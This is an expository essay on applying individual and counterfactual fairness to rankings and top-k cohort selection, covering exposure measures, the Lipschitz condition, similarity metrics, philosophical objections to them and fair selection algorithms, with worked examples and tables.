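# Individual and Counterfactual Fairness in Ranking

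## Ranked lists and the usual group measures of fairness

Individual fairness and counterfactual fairness are two criteria for judging how an algorithm treats a particular person. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group. Both teams had in mind decisions about one person at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. A great deal of software produces lists instead, such as the applicants a recruiter sees, the freelancers on a hiring site, or the results of a search. Applying the two criteria to lists is harder than it looks. Most research on fair ranking instead compares groups, typically women with men or one race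 with another, and measures whether each group gets its share of the high positions.

### From scores to lists

A ranking is a permutation of a set of candidates, so each candidate holds exactly one position and no two share one. The order nearly always comes from a score. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of an admissions officer who marks eight applicants from 1 to 5 on school grades, a verbal test and a mathematics test, then adds up each applicant's marks and sorts by the total. This is a score-based ranker because a person chose the formula.

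A learned ranker adjusts a scoring function until its predictions are close to the true scores of past candidates, then uses the function to score and sort new ones. The function can reflect chance patterns in the training data. If men happen to fill the top places in a small training set, the function may give weight to sex and rank a new male applicant above a woman whose true score is better.

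The score is usually called relevance, whether the system ranks documents for a query or applicants for a job. Some authors define it exactly. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), a relevance of 0.77 means that 77 per cent of the employers who run the search would find the applicant suitable.

Few readers need the whole list. The admissions officer interviews only the first four applicants, which is a top-k selection with k = 4. The order within the four still matters if the interviews take place in ranked order, but if the officer instead admits all four, only membership in the top four matters.

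Researchers wrote most definitions of fairness for classifiers, programs that put a label such as "approve" or "reject" on each person. A classifier can label each person without looking at the others, so a bank can approve two identical applicants. A ranking cannot put both of them first. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, add that a ranking has no plain good or bad outcome either: a place in the top five is at least as good as one in the top ten, which is at least as good as one in the top twenty. (A bank with money for a single loan has the ranker's problem too, so the real divide is between independent decisions and competing ones.)

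*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) distinguishes producer fairness, which concerns the people who appear in a list, from consumer fairness, which concerns the people who read it. Producer fairness covers whether a woman appears as high as she should among a recruiter's applicants, and consumer fairness covers whether a woman looking for work sees the same job recommendations as a man would. Most work on ranking concerns producer fairness, and it accounts for readers by measuring how much worse the list serves them once it is fair to the people in it.

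### Position bias and exposure

High positions are valuable because readers favour them more than relevance would justify, a tendency called position bias. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) tested for it in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* by randomly shuffling some lists of recommended articles. On Sowiport, a digital library, the top position drew 53 per cent more clicks than it would have without position bias, and in JabRef, a reference manager, it drew 87 per cent more.

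The same thing happens when people choose whom to hire. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers and pick four freelancers out of ten. All ten fitted on one page without scrolling, but a lower rank still reduced a candidate's chances of being picked, even after the study controlled for reviews, reliability and experience. Rank mattered most for the first pick. Participants had been told that the ranking algorithm had more information about the candidates than they did, so part of the effect is probably trust in the ranking.

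Exposure turns position bias into a number. Each position gets a weight that stands for the attention it brings, and the commonest choice is 1/log₂(1 + position):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The curve comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of how well a list serves its reader. In its simplest form, DCG multiplies each candidate's relevance by the weight of their position and adds up the products. Sorting by relevance gives the highest possible DCG, because swapping a less relevant candidate with a more relevant one lower on the list raises the total.

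The curve is a conventional description of real attention, and Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, list several alternatives. The choice of curve can change whether a ranking counts as fair. If readers stop after each candidate with probability one half, positions 4 to 6 get an eighth as much attention as positions 1 to 3, whereas under the logarithmic weights they get more than half as much. No curve that only falls can describe every automated reader. The AI shopping agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first product presented in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, which fits a falling curve. But two of the language models that compared pairs of résumés in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) chose the weaker résumé more often than not when it came second.

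### A ranking as a lottery

With a single ordering, one of two equal candidates has to stand above the other. A randomised ranking gets round this by drawing the ordering from a lottery, so that both can have the same chance of each position. Describing a lottery in full takes a probability for every possible ordering, and ten candidates have more than 3.6 million. Exposure depends on much less. As *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) sets out, one can summarise the lottery in a table of each candidate's probability of holding each position, which for ten candidates has 100 entries. Each row sums to one because the candidate must land somewhere, and each column sums to one because somebody must hold the position. For three candidates a table might look like this:

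| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

A candidate's exposure is the sum of the position weights, each multiplied by the candidate's probability of being ranked in that position. For A, this is 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 = 0.82.

Such a table always corresponds to a lottery over orderings, because a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann shows that every table of probabilities whose rows and columns each sum to one is a weighted mix of orderings. Drawing a position for each candidate separately would not work, because A and B could both draw first place. Instead, one can build the lottery one ordering at a time, starting with an ordering whose entries in the table are all above zero. The ordering A, B, C has entries 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75. The smallest entry, 0.25, becomes the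 probability of that ordering, and one subtracts it from all three. The ordering B, A, C now has three entries of 0.50, so it gets probability 0.50. Subtracting again leaves 0.25 in each of the cells for A, C, B, so that ordering gets the remaining probability of 0.25.

Every round empties at least one cell, so the procedure must end. Singh and Joachims cite another theorem that limits the number of orderings needed for n candidates to (n − 1)² + 1. For six candidates, the limit is 26 of the 720 possible orderings.

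More than one lottery over orderings can usually produce the same table of each candidate's chances of each position. If each of three candidates has a one-third chance of each position, an even lottery over ABC, BCA and CAB produces the table, and so does an even lottery over ACB, BAC and CBA. Each candidate gets the same exposure under both lotteries, but A ranks above B two times in three under the first and one time in three under the second. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) uses this freedom to search for a lottery that gives little weight to orderings whose effect on attention is unknown.

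### Shares of the top, and shares of attention

The oldest group measures count the members of each group. In the example of Zehlike and colleagues, half of the eight applicants are women, but three of the four highest scorers are men. Proportional representation in the top four requires two women and two men. The officer can achieve this by replacing the man in fourth place, who has 10 points, with the woman in fifth, who has 8, which lowers the four interviewees' combined score from 47 to 45. The two women are now third and fourth. If interviews run in order and may stop early, the officer can ask for the numbers of women and men to be as close to equal as possible in every prefix, meaning the first one, two, three and four positions. Moving the woman with 11 points above the man with 12 achieves that.

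Yang and Stoyanovich measure unfairness by taking the gap, at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on, between the protected group's share of the list so far and its share of the whole list. They divide each gap by the logarithm of the cut-off, so that gaps near the top count for more, then add up the results and scale the sum to run from 0 (fair) to 1. The re-ranking algorithm *FA\*IR* (2017) instead applies a significance test to each prefix of the list. A ranking fails if any prefix has so few protected candidates that tossing a suitably weighted coin once for each position would rarely produce that few.

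A measure that compares group shares only at certain cut-offs can miss differences in exposure. In an example from Pitoura and colleagues, four of ten items belong to the protected group and hold positions 2, 5, 9 and 10. They make up 40 per cent of both the first five positions and the whole list, so a measure with cut-offs at 5 and 10 is zero. But their average exposure is 0.40, against 0.49 for the other six items.

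Singh and Joachims work with exposure directly. They define a group's exposure as the average over its members and propose two main constraints:

- Equal exposure: the two groups have the same average exposure.
- Merit-proportional exposure: average exposure divided by average relevance is the same for both groups.

Singh and Joachims call these constraints demographic parity and disparate treatment. Raj and Ekstrand reasonably object to the second name, because the wider literature would count the exposure a system gives people as an impact, not a treatment. A third constraint replaces exposure with expected clicks, which Singh and Joachims model as exposure times relevance. All three constraints are linear in the entries of the probability table, so a standard linear program can find the table with the highest expected DCG among those that satisfy the chosen constraint. The Birkhoff and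 von Neumann procedure then turns that table into a lottery over rankings.

Fairness measures that average over the whole list can miss unfairness at the top, which is a problem when only the top counts. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, give the example of officials who send resources only to the highest-ranked disaster sites. Equal exposure over the full list may not ensure equal exposure among those sites, so the paper restricts the measure to the top K. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked eleven group measures against thirteen properties they considered desirable and found that most had only a few. For example, Yang and Stoyanovich's measure cannot show which of the two groups is worse off.

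Better positions do not guarantee better outcomes. Sühr and colleagues re-ranked their freelancers, 30 per cent of whom were women, to move women nearer the top. For jobs helping people move house, the women's share of first picks rose from 10.3 to 27.7 per cent, but their share of all four picks rose only from 23.3 to 28.5 per cent. Where the men had completed far more tasks, that share rose only from 16.5 to 18.4 per cent.

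### Six job seekers

Singh and Joachims's best-known example has six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men in positions 1 to 3, with an average exposure of about 0.71, and the women in positions 4 to 6, with about 0.39. A difference of 0.03 in average relevance, roughly 4 per cent, produces a 45 per cent difference in average exposure. (The paper's text gives 30 per cent, which does not follow from its weights.) Relevance here reflects what employers want, whether their reasons are good or bad. Singh and Joachims remark that the 0.03 might itself come from 3 per cent of employers being prejudiced, a problem they leave aside.

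Equal exposure can be achieved here with a fall in DCG of only about 0.4 per cent. A fair coin chooses between two orders that alternate men and women, one starting with the best man and the other with the best woman, with each sex in order of relevance. Both groups then have an average exposure of 0.55, and no other lottery with equal exposure has a higher DCG. Merit-proportional exposure gives the men about 4 per cent more exposure than the women, to match their higher relevance. A biased coin that puts a man first 57 per cent of the time achieves this.

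Singh and Joachims also try groups that differ widely in relevance, with values of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 for the men and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for the women. Equal exposure does not depend on relevance, so the answer is the same fair coin, but it now lowers the list's DCG for employers by about a fifth. With these position weights, no table of probabilities can make exposure proportional to merit. The men's average relevance is some 40 times the women's, but even sorting strictly by relevance gives the men only 1.8 times the exposure.

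The fair coin also does little for individual applicants. In the original example, it gives the three men exposures of 0.82, 0.47 and 0.37, and the three women the same, although relevance differs by only 0.01 from one person to the next within each group. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) makes the general point that a method can even out exposure between two groups while concentrating it on a few members of each. Singh and Joachims saw in their own results that the steep drop they had considered unfair between the sexes remained among the men. They noted that their framework allows groups of one person each, which turns the group constraint into a requirement about individuals.

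## Dwork and colleagues: treat similar people similarly

In Singh and Joachims's example, the fair coin left steep drops between nearly equal applicants. Individual fairness forbids such drops. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a newspaper report on an advertising network that tracked people across websites and assigned each to one of 66 market segments. One segment, "White Picket Fences", was for people aged 25 to 44 with children and a household income of about $50,000. A credit card company used the segments to choose which card to show each visitor. The worry was steering, in which a lender illegally guides members of minorities towards worse offers.

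### The Lipschitz condition

The criterion needs a similarity metric, written d(x, y), which gives the distance between any two people x and y for the task. Here it runs from 0, for people who should count as the same, to 1, for people who are as different as possible. The criterion also needs a classifier M that works by lottery. M gives each person x a probability of each outcome, and Mx stands for that distribution. The classifier is individually fair if every pair of people satisfies

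D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Under it, two people's treatment can differ by no more than the people themselves do.

D can be total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two people's probabilities of each outcome. The philosopher Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One has a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores wealth and puts the two 0.01 apart. An algorithm that admits them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 breaks the condition. Their probabilities of admission and rejection each differ by 0.2, so the total variation distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2, which is more than 0.01.

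Without a lottery, the condition would be nearly unusable, because the distance between two people's outcomes could only be 0 if they were the same or 1 if they were different. A bank with a fixed cut-off would break the condition whenever two people less than 1 apart fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. With a lottery, the bank can let the chance of a loan rise gradually with creditworthiness.

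Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including any that gives everyone the same distribution. Dwork and colleagues let the company choose among them by stating a loss for each outcome and each person. They then look for the probabilities that minimize average loss while satisfying the condition for every pair. Removing the absolute values in total variation turns this into a linear program. De Raaij (2026) does this in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, by adding a helper variable for each pair and outcome. Each helper must be at least as large as the difference between the two people's probabilities of that outcome, taken in either order, and half the sum of a pair's helpers must be at most d(x, y).

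In the advertising example, the network holds the data and solves the optimization problem, while the card company supplies only its loss function. Using the same metric, one company can target people with poor credit and another can target people with good credit. Neither can give two people of similar creditworthiness very different chances of being placed in a segment.

### Consequences for groups

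Dwork and colleagues wanted to catch abuses that group measures miss. Statistical parity requires each outcome to be equally common in two groups. A firm can satisfy it by interviewing the required number of minority candidates but choosing the weakest, then cite their poor results as a reason to hire fewer. The Lipschitz condition rules this out as long as the metric places strong candidates from both groups close together.

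The condition also guarantees approximate statistical parity between two groups if the earthmover distance between them is small. Imagine each group as a heap of earth spread over the space of possible people, with both heaps weighing the same. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one heap into the other. Dwork and colleagues proved that, in an individually fair classifier, the rate of any outcome differs between the two groups by at most this distance. They also proved that some individually fair classifier reaches this limit, provided that d never exceeds 1 and obeys the triangle inequality (going via a third person is never shorter), so under these assumptions the condition guarantees near-parity only when the distance is small.

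If the distance between two of the six job seekers is their difference in relevance, then shifting each person by 0.03 turns one group into the other. An individually fair classifier that judged each person separately could therefore shortlist men at a rate at most 3 percentage points higher than women.

The guarantee is weak when groups differ a lot. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a protected group makes up a tenth of the population. Nine-tenths of its members have low credit scores, compared with a tenth of everyone else. If people with low scores are at distance 1 from people with high scores and at distance 0 from each other, the earthmover distance between the two groups is 0.8. A lender can then satisfy the Lipschitz condition while showing its worse loan offer to 90 per cent of the group and 10 per cent of everyone else. It could also replace that offer with a hostile message,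 which would drive away most of the group and few other customers. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest imposing statistical parity and keeping the Lipschitz condition only within each group. Their method also matches members of the two groups so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, which prevents the lender from reaching parity by favouring the wrong people.

### From outcomes to positions

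To apply the condition to a ranking, one can treat each position as an outcome. Suppose a list contains only A and B, who are 0.01 apart. If A always comes first, A's distribution over positions is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). The total variation distance between them is 1, a hundred times what the condition allows.

If A instead comes first with probability p, A's distribution is (p, 1 − p) and B's is (1 − p, p). The distance between them is |2p − 1|, so p can be at most 0.505, and the two nearly equal candidates must have nearly equal chances of coming first.

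The limit on p depends on how one measures outcomes. If one compares expected exposure, with weights of 1 and 0.63, A's exposure exceeds B's by 0.37 × (2p − 1), so the distance of 0.01 limits p to about 0.514. Dwork and colleagues also consider the logarithm of the ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome. This measure would limit p to 0.5025 at the same distance, although they intended it for a metric on which very different people are much more than 1 apart.

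In longer lists, two candidates can have equal exposure and never share a position. With three candidates, one who is always second has an exposure of 0.63, and so does one who comes first 26 per cent of the time and third otherwise. The total variation distance between their distributions is 1. If the benefit of a position is proportional to the attention it brings, they are equally well off. If only the top candidate gets a job offer, the candidate who is always second has no chance of one, while the other has a 26 per cent chance. Comparing whole distributions is safer, because a total variation distance of 0.01 also limits the difference in exposure, and in the chance of reaching the top k for any k, to 0.01.

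The linear program for a whole list combines the Lipschitz condition with the table of position probabilities that Singh and Joachims use. Write P(i, j) for candidate i's probability of holding position j, u(i) for the candidate's relevance and v(j) for the position's weight. The program is:

- Maximise the sum of u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j) over all candidates and positions, which is the expected DCG.
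- Every row and every column of P must sum to one, and no entry may be negative.
- For every pair of candidates i and k, half the sum over positions of |P(i, j) − P(k, j)| must be at most d(i, k).

The original program has no equivalent of the rule that columns sum to one, so a bank can approve everybody. De Raaij's helper variables make the last constraint linear but enlarge the program. A list of 100 candidates has 4,950 pairs and requires 495,000 helper variables. A solution always exists because the uniform lottery, which gives each candidate the same chance of every position, makes all the rows identical.

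For the six job seekers, again with the difference in relevance as the distance, the solution is close to the uniform lottery:

| Relevance | 1st | Each of 2nd to 5th | 6th | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.167 | 0.142 | 0.567 |
| 0.79 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.560 |
| 0.78 | 0.172 | 0.167 | 0.162 | 0.554 |
| 0.77 | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.548 |
| 0.76 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.541 |
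| 0.75 | 0.142 | 0.167 | 0.192 | 0.535 |

The DCG is about 0.7 per cent lower than under sorting, compared with 0.4 per cent lower for the coin that equalised exposure between the sexes. The loss is slightly larger, but the steep drops between neighbours disappear. The average exposures of men and women are also only 0.019 apart, although the program does not use anyone's sex.

The condition allows much more unequal treatment when differences in relevance are larger. In Singh and Joachims's other example, every man's relevance is at least 0.77 higher than every woman's. A lottery that ranks the three men above the three women 88 per cent of the time and below them otherwise, with each sex in random order, is individually fair in this case.

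These guarantees apply to the lottery before the draw. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) calls this ex-ante fairness, or fairness of the procedure, as opposed to ex-post fairness, which depends only on the final outcome. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) notes that some of the rankings a lottery produces must in general violate the individual constraints. If there is only one job, a candidate who comes last in the draw is not compensated by having had a fair chance.

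### Why fair scores do not give fair ranks

Dwork and colleagues proved that the individual fairness guarantee survives any further processing that uses only one person's outcome at a time. For example, if two people's score distributions are 0.01 apart, their chances of clearing any cut-off differ by at most 0.01. Most rankings are made by sorting scores, which the proof does not cover because sorting uses everyone's scores together. Sorting individually fair scores therefore may not produce an individually fair ranking.

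A small example shows how badly the shortcut can fail. Draw a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, give B that number as a score, and give A that number plus one. A's score is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 101, and B's anything from 1 to 100, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01. Yet A outranks B in every draw, and their position distributions are at distance 1. The Lipschitz condition limits each person's distribution separately and puts no limit on how the draws go together. (Choosing exactly k people raises a similar difficulty, since one person's selection uses up a place.)

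If the scores are drawn independently, two candidates' position distributions are at most twice as far apart as their score distributions, however long the list. Ordinary rankers instead compute one fixed score for each candidate, and fairness then usually means that similar candidates get close scores. Two candidates with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 may satisfy that standard, but if fifty others score between them, they could land in positions 1 and 52, with exposures of 1.00 and 0.17.

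### Finding a similarity metric

All of this takes d as given. Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying the metric was one of the hardest parts of their framework. Ideally it would capture who is truly similar to whom, but they expected to settle for society's best current approximation. They imagined that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They pointed out that lenders already use credit scores as rough metrics, and colleges use combinations of grades and test results. Machine learning might supply distances within a group, but comparisons across groups might need human insight. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) gave a less hopeful assessment. Defining the metric seemed to require solving a fairness problem first, and it was unclear whether individual fairness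 could ever be practical.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, showed how to work without the full metric. A panel of experts judges a small random sample of pairs, and its answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. Because no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, Kim and colleagues require it only on average within each of many sets of pairs. In each set, the average difference between two people's predictions must not exceed their average distance by more than a small tolerance.

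The strength of this guarantee depends on the sets. If they are only broad racial groups, and one group has better credit on average, a classifier could favour everyone in that group, including its unqualified members, over qualified members of the other. Kim and colleagues therefore use a much richer collection, such as every set of pairs that a short decision tree can pick out. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles it. If the pairs in one set are on average 0.01 apart and the tolerance is also 0.01, at least 80 per cent of those pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition to within 0.1. The guarantee may still give no protection to a person whose mistreatment no simple rule can pick out.

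Others have tried to recover the metric itself. Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies on a fair-minded human "arbiter" to judge people's distances from a few representative individuals, then extends those judgements to people the arbiter has never seen. The arbiter must give some of these distances as numbers, which people may find hard. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask arbiters only whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k. They assume that the metric is a weighted combination of differences in people's features, and that arbiters make more mistakes when j and k are almost equally close to i. Under these assumptions, if the two squared distances differ by 1, an arbiter picks the closer person 73 per cent of the time.

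Olson and colleagues proved that their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. They also trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and found them almost equally fair under the true one, with a difference of less than 1 per cent on their measure. They used real data on employment, credit card default and diabetes, but generated the "true" metrics at random and simulated the arbiters' answers. They sampled half of all possible questions, which comes to about 840,000 answers for their synthetic data sets of 120 people. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form from a huge number of answers, but not whether people's judgements of similarity have that form. Some ranking models also learn a metric from data, but in his 2026 notes De Raaij still treats the choice of metric as unsettled.

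### Fleisher's objections

Olson and colleagues' model treats an arbiter's mistakes as chance errors that cancel out over many answers, but Fleisher argues that many human errors are shared biases, which remain however many answers are collected. If most arbiters underrate black applicants, asking more of them only gives a more precise estimate of a prejudiced metric. Fleisher accepts that ethics cannot do without human judgement and recommends checking a learned metric against group measures, which can reveal biases visible only in the totals. That seems right, though it makes individual fairness depend on the measures it was supposed to improve on.

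Even unbiased arbiters would have to know which differences matter. Fleisher compares two universities whose admissions algorithms both take race into account. One prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each algorithm is individually fair under some similarity metric. Only a prior moral judgement separates them, so Fleisher concludes that the condition cannot define fairness. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) agrees that treating like cases alike is an empty principle without a separate standard for which cases are alike.

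A defender can reply that the metric is still useful for collecting moral judgements and applying them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising. It also fits Dwork and colleagues' proposal, which left the metric to public debate. The objection weakens the claim that individual fairness defines fairness more than it weakens the case for using it as a tool.

Fleisher also gives cases where treating everyone similarly is still unfair. A college could reject every applicant, or a court's software could raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Fleisher thinks a rejected applicant could properly complain of unfairness, though one might reply that these are wrongs of another kind, such as injustice. Neither case carries over to rankings, because every position must be filled, so a ranker cannot move everyone down.

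A related problem does carry over to ranking. Räz (2022) shows in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that one can "fold" a range of scores so that people within it swap order, without increasing the distance between any two people. Folding the range from 60 to 70 leaves a score of 60 where it is and turns 70 into 50. Scores above 70 all fall by 20, so 75 becomes 55. If a group is concentrated in the folded range, its best members now score worst. In a ranking, one can reverse every ordering in an individually fair lottery. The distances between candidates' distributions stay the same, so the reversed lottery is individually fair too, and only the aim of maximising DCG rules it out. In the example with large differences in relevance, the reversed lottery would put the three women, whom almost no employer finds suitable, on top 88 per cent of the time.

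Fleisher's last objection is that no metric can exist for some tasks. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, and the committee reasonably remains undecided. Suppose the metric measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student, Alice. If indecision means equal distance, Bridget must be as far from Alice as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it. This is a contradiction, because the higher score moves Claire closer to Alice. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, but points out that this would constrain treatment less because a partial order does not measure the size of differences.

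Fleisher's objection is weaker against a metric that measures similarity rather than quality, because being undecided between two people does not imply that they are equally far from a third. Dwork and colleagues noted that a credit score is naturally read as a measure of quality, but that this reading is less clear for a metric built from several attributes. In ranking, the obvious metric is the difference in relevance, and relevance measures quality, so the objection applies fully.

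Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several, and that violations of it are evidence of unfairness. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that individual fairness is not even necessary for fairness, because there is no principled way to choose the metric. If a learning algorithm chooses it, that algorithm's own fairness is in question, and equally accurate algorithms may produce very different metrics. Eva instead proposes that the difference between two groups' average risk scores should be no larger than the difference between their actual rates of the predicted outcome. This test needs no metric on individuals, but it cannot detect when a strong and a weak applicant from the same group have their scores swapped, because the group's average stays the same. Eva replies that other group measures, such as error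 rates, would detect many such swaps. But a single swap in a large group would barely change those measures, however much it mattered to the stronger applicant.

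## Choosing exactly k people without breaking individual fairness

An employer with ten interview slots does not have to put the applicants in order, but does have to choose exactly ten. This is simpler than ranking, although the applicants still compete for places. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, named the task cohort selection. Given a pool of people, a similarity metric d and a number k, one must choose exactly k people so that every pair x and y satisfies

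|Pr(x is chosen) − Pr(y is chosen)| ≤ d(x, y)

This is the Lipschitz condition with two possible outcomes, chosen and not chosen. The probabilities cover all randomness in the process, including the order in which people are considered. Choosing k people uniformly at random satisfies the condition, so the hard part is satisfying it while still choosing strong candidates.

### When the places run out

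Suppose a firm has one job and ten equally good applicants, all at distance 0 from one another. Its classifier accepts each with probability 1/2, which is individually fair. A manager runs the classifier on the applications one at a time, stops at the first acceptance, and gives the job to the tenth applicant if the other nine are rejected. The first applicant then gets the job with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and the tenth with probability 1/512.

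The order in which applicants are considered is seldom neutral. Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends or relatives at a firm tend to hear about openings first. In *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) describe screeners at a large European company who sorted the applicant pool by a field such as last name, aimed to spend a minute on each person, and looked for people who met minimum requirements. Some read the whole pool and some only part of it. If two applicants meet the requirements and one place is left, a screener who stops early gives it to whichever comes first.

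Alvarez and colleagues also simulated a screener whose judgement gets worse with fatigue. This screener could meet a quota for the protected group and still score similar candidates differently because of their positions in the pile, which checking the quota would not have revealed.

### Shuffling and weighting

Dwork and Ilvento offer two ways to use an individually fair classifier to choose a fair cohort. One of them, PermuteThenClassify, shuffles the pool and runs the classifier on each person in turn until it has accepted k people. If the number of people left ever equals the number of open places, it accepts everyone left. In the example above, this gives each applicant a one-in-ten chance.

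The proof that this works for any individually fair classifier pairs each ordering with the one in which x and y trade positions. In each pair, x's chance of being selected in one ordering differs from y's chance in the other by at most the difference between the classifier's probabilities of accepting them. Every ordering is equally likely, so the same limit holds on average. The method's weakness is that a strict classifier may accept only a few people, and most of the places then go to whoever is at the end of the shuffled list.

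WeightedSampling weights every group of k people by the sum of its members' acceptance probabilities, then draws one group with probability proportional to its weight. It is fair as long as the classifier, used on its own, would accept at least one person on average. Without that requirement, suppose only one person had any chance of acceptance, however small. Every group with positive weight would include that person, so they would be certain to be selected while similar people had much lower chances.

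Dwork and Ilvento considered the method computationally demanding, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100. A faster procedure is to choose one person with probability proportional to their acceptance probability, then fill the other k − 1 places at random from everybody else. This gives each possible group exactly the same probability as the original method. It also shows that the classifier's judgement affects only one of the k places.

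Both methods need the whole pool in advance, or at least its size. Some employers have to answer each applicant immediately, and Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can make fairness impossible. Suppose the employer doesn't know how many people will apply and has no control over the order. The first k applicants might be the whole pool, so the employer must accept all of them to be sure of filling the places. The next applicant then has no chance, and the condition fails if that person is less than distance 1 from anyone already accepted. An employer who knows the size of the pool can pick k positions at random beforehand and accept the applicants who arrive in those positions, but this ignores merit. If the order is already random, the employer can run PermuteThenClassify without the shuffle.

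Quotas can also rule out a fair solution. Say a college has 100 places and must give half of them to students who can pay full fees. Fifty applicants can pay and 250 cannot, and ability is distributed in the same way in both groups. All fifty who can pay get in, while the rest have an average chance of 0.2. At least one applicant who cannot pay therefore has a chance of 0.2 or less, even though an equally able applicant who can pay is certain of a place. Running PermuteThenClassify separately on each group can still ensure fairness within that group.

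### The best fair cohort

The two methods guarantee fairness but don't try to choose the best cohort that fairness allows. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose it. The paper treats the classifier's acceptance probabilities as scores and assumes that they are individually fair under some unknown metric. Without knowing the metric, the only way to guarantee fairness is to keep any two people's chances of selection at least as close together as their scores. Within that limit, the method maximises the expected total score of the people chosen.

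If the scores add up to less than k, the solution adds the same constant to all of them and cuts off the results at 1. If they add up to more than k, it subtracts the same constant from all of them and cuts off the results at 0. The constant makes the resulting selection probabilities add up to k. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gaps between people, and cutting off can only shrink them. No fair alternative does better, because moving probability from a lower scorer to a higher one would widen a gap that is already at its limit.

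In their example, four candidates have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and there are two places. The scores add up to 1.9, so each candidate gets an extra 0.025:

| Candidate | Score | Chance of selection | Chance if A's score were 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.875 |

Separate coin tosses might select more or fewer than k people, so the draws have to depend on one another. Bairaktari, Nguyen and Ullman (2021), in *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities*, describe a procedure that handles two people at a time. If their selection probabilities add up to 1 or less, one person's probability becomes the whole sum and the other's becomes 0. If the sum is more than 1, one person is selected and the other's probability becomes the amount above 1. The procedure chooses between the two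 people at random, with odds that keep each person's overall chance of selection the same.

A and B are paired first. Their values sum to 0.45, and A takes the whole sum with probability 0.125/0.45, or about 28 per cent; otherwise B does. Whoever takes it is then paired with C. Since 0.45 + 0.625 = 1.075, one of these two gets the first place and the other continues with 0.075. That person is paired with D, and since 0.075 + 0.925 = 1, one of them gets the second place. D gets it 92.5 per cent of the time.

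Bairaktari and colleagues compared their rule with the two older methods on three candidates with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, again with two places. Their rule, which is optimal, always takes the strongest candidate, for an expected total score of 1.5. PermuteThenClassify gets about 1.46 and WeightedSampling 1.375. Dwork and Ilvento had expected WeightedSampling to score higher than PermuteThenClassify in general, but here it scores lower.

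All this assumes that the scores measure what the employer wants. When they may not, Bairaktari and colleagues maximize the smallest ratio of selection probability to score, which protects the employer whatever turns out to matter. If the scores add up to k or less, the solution is the same as before. Otherwise, they multiply all the scores by the same factor instead of subtracting a constant.

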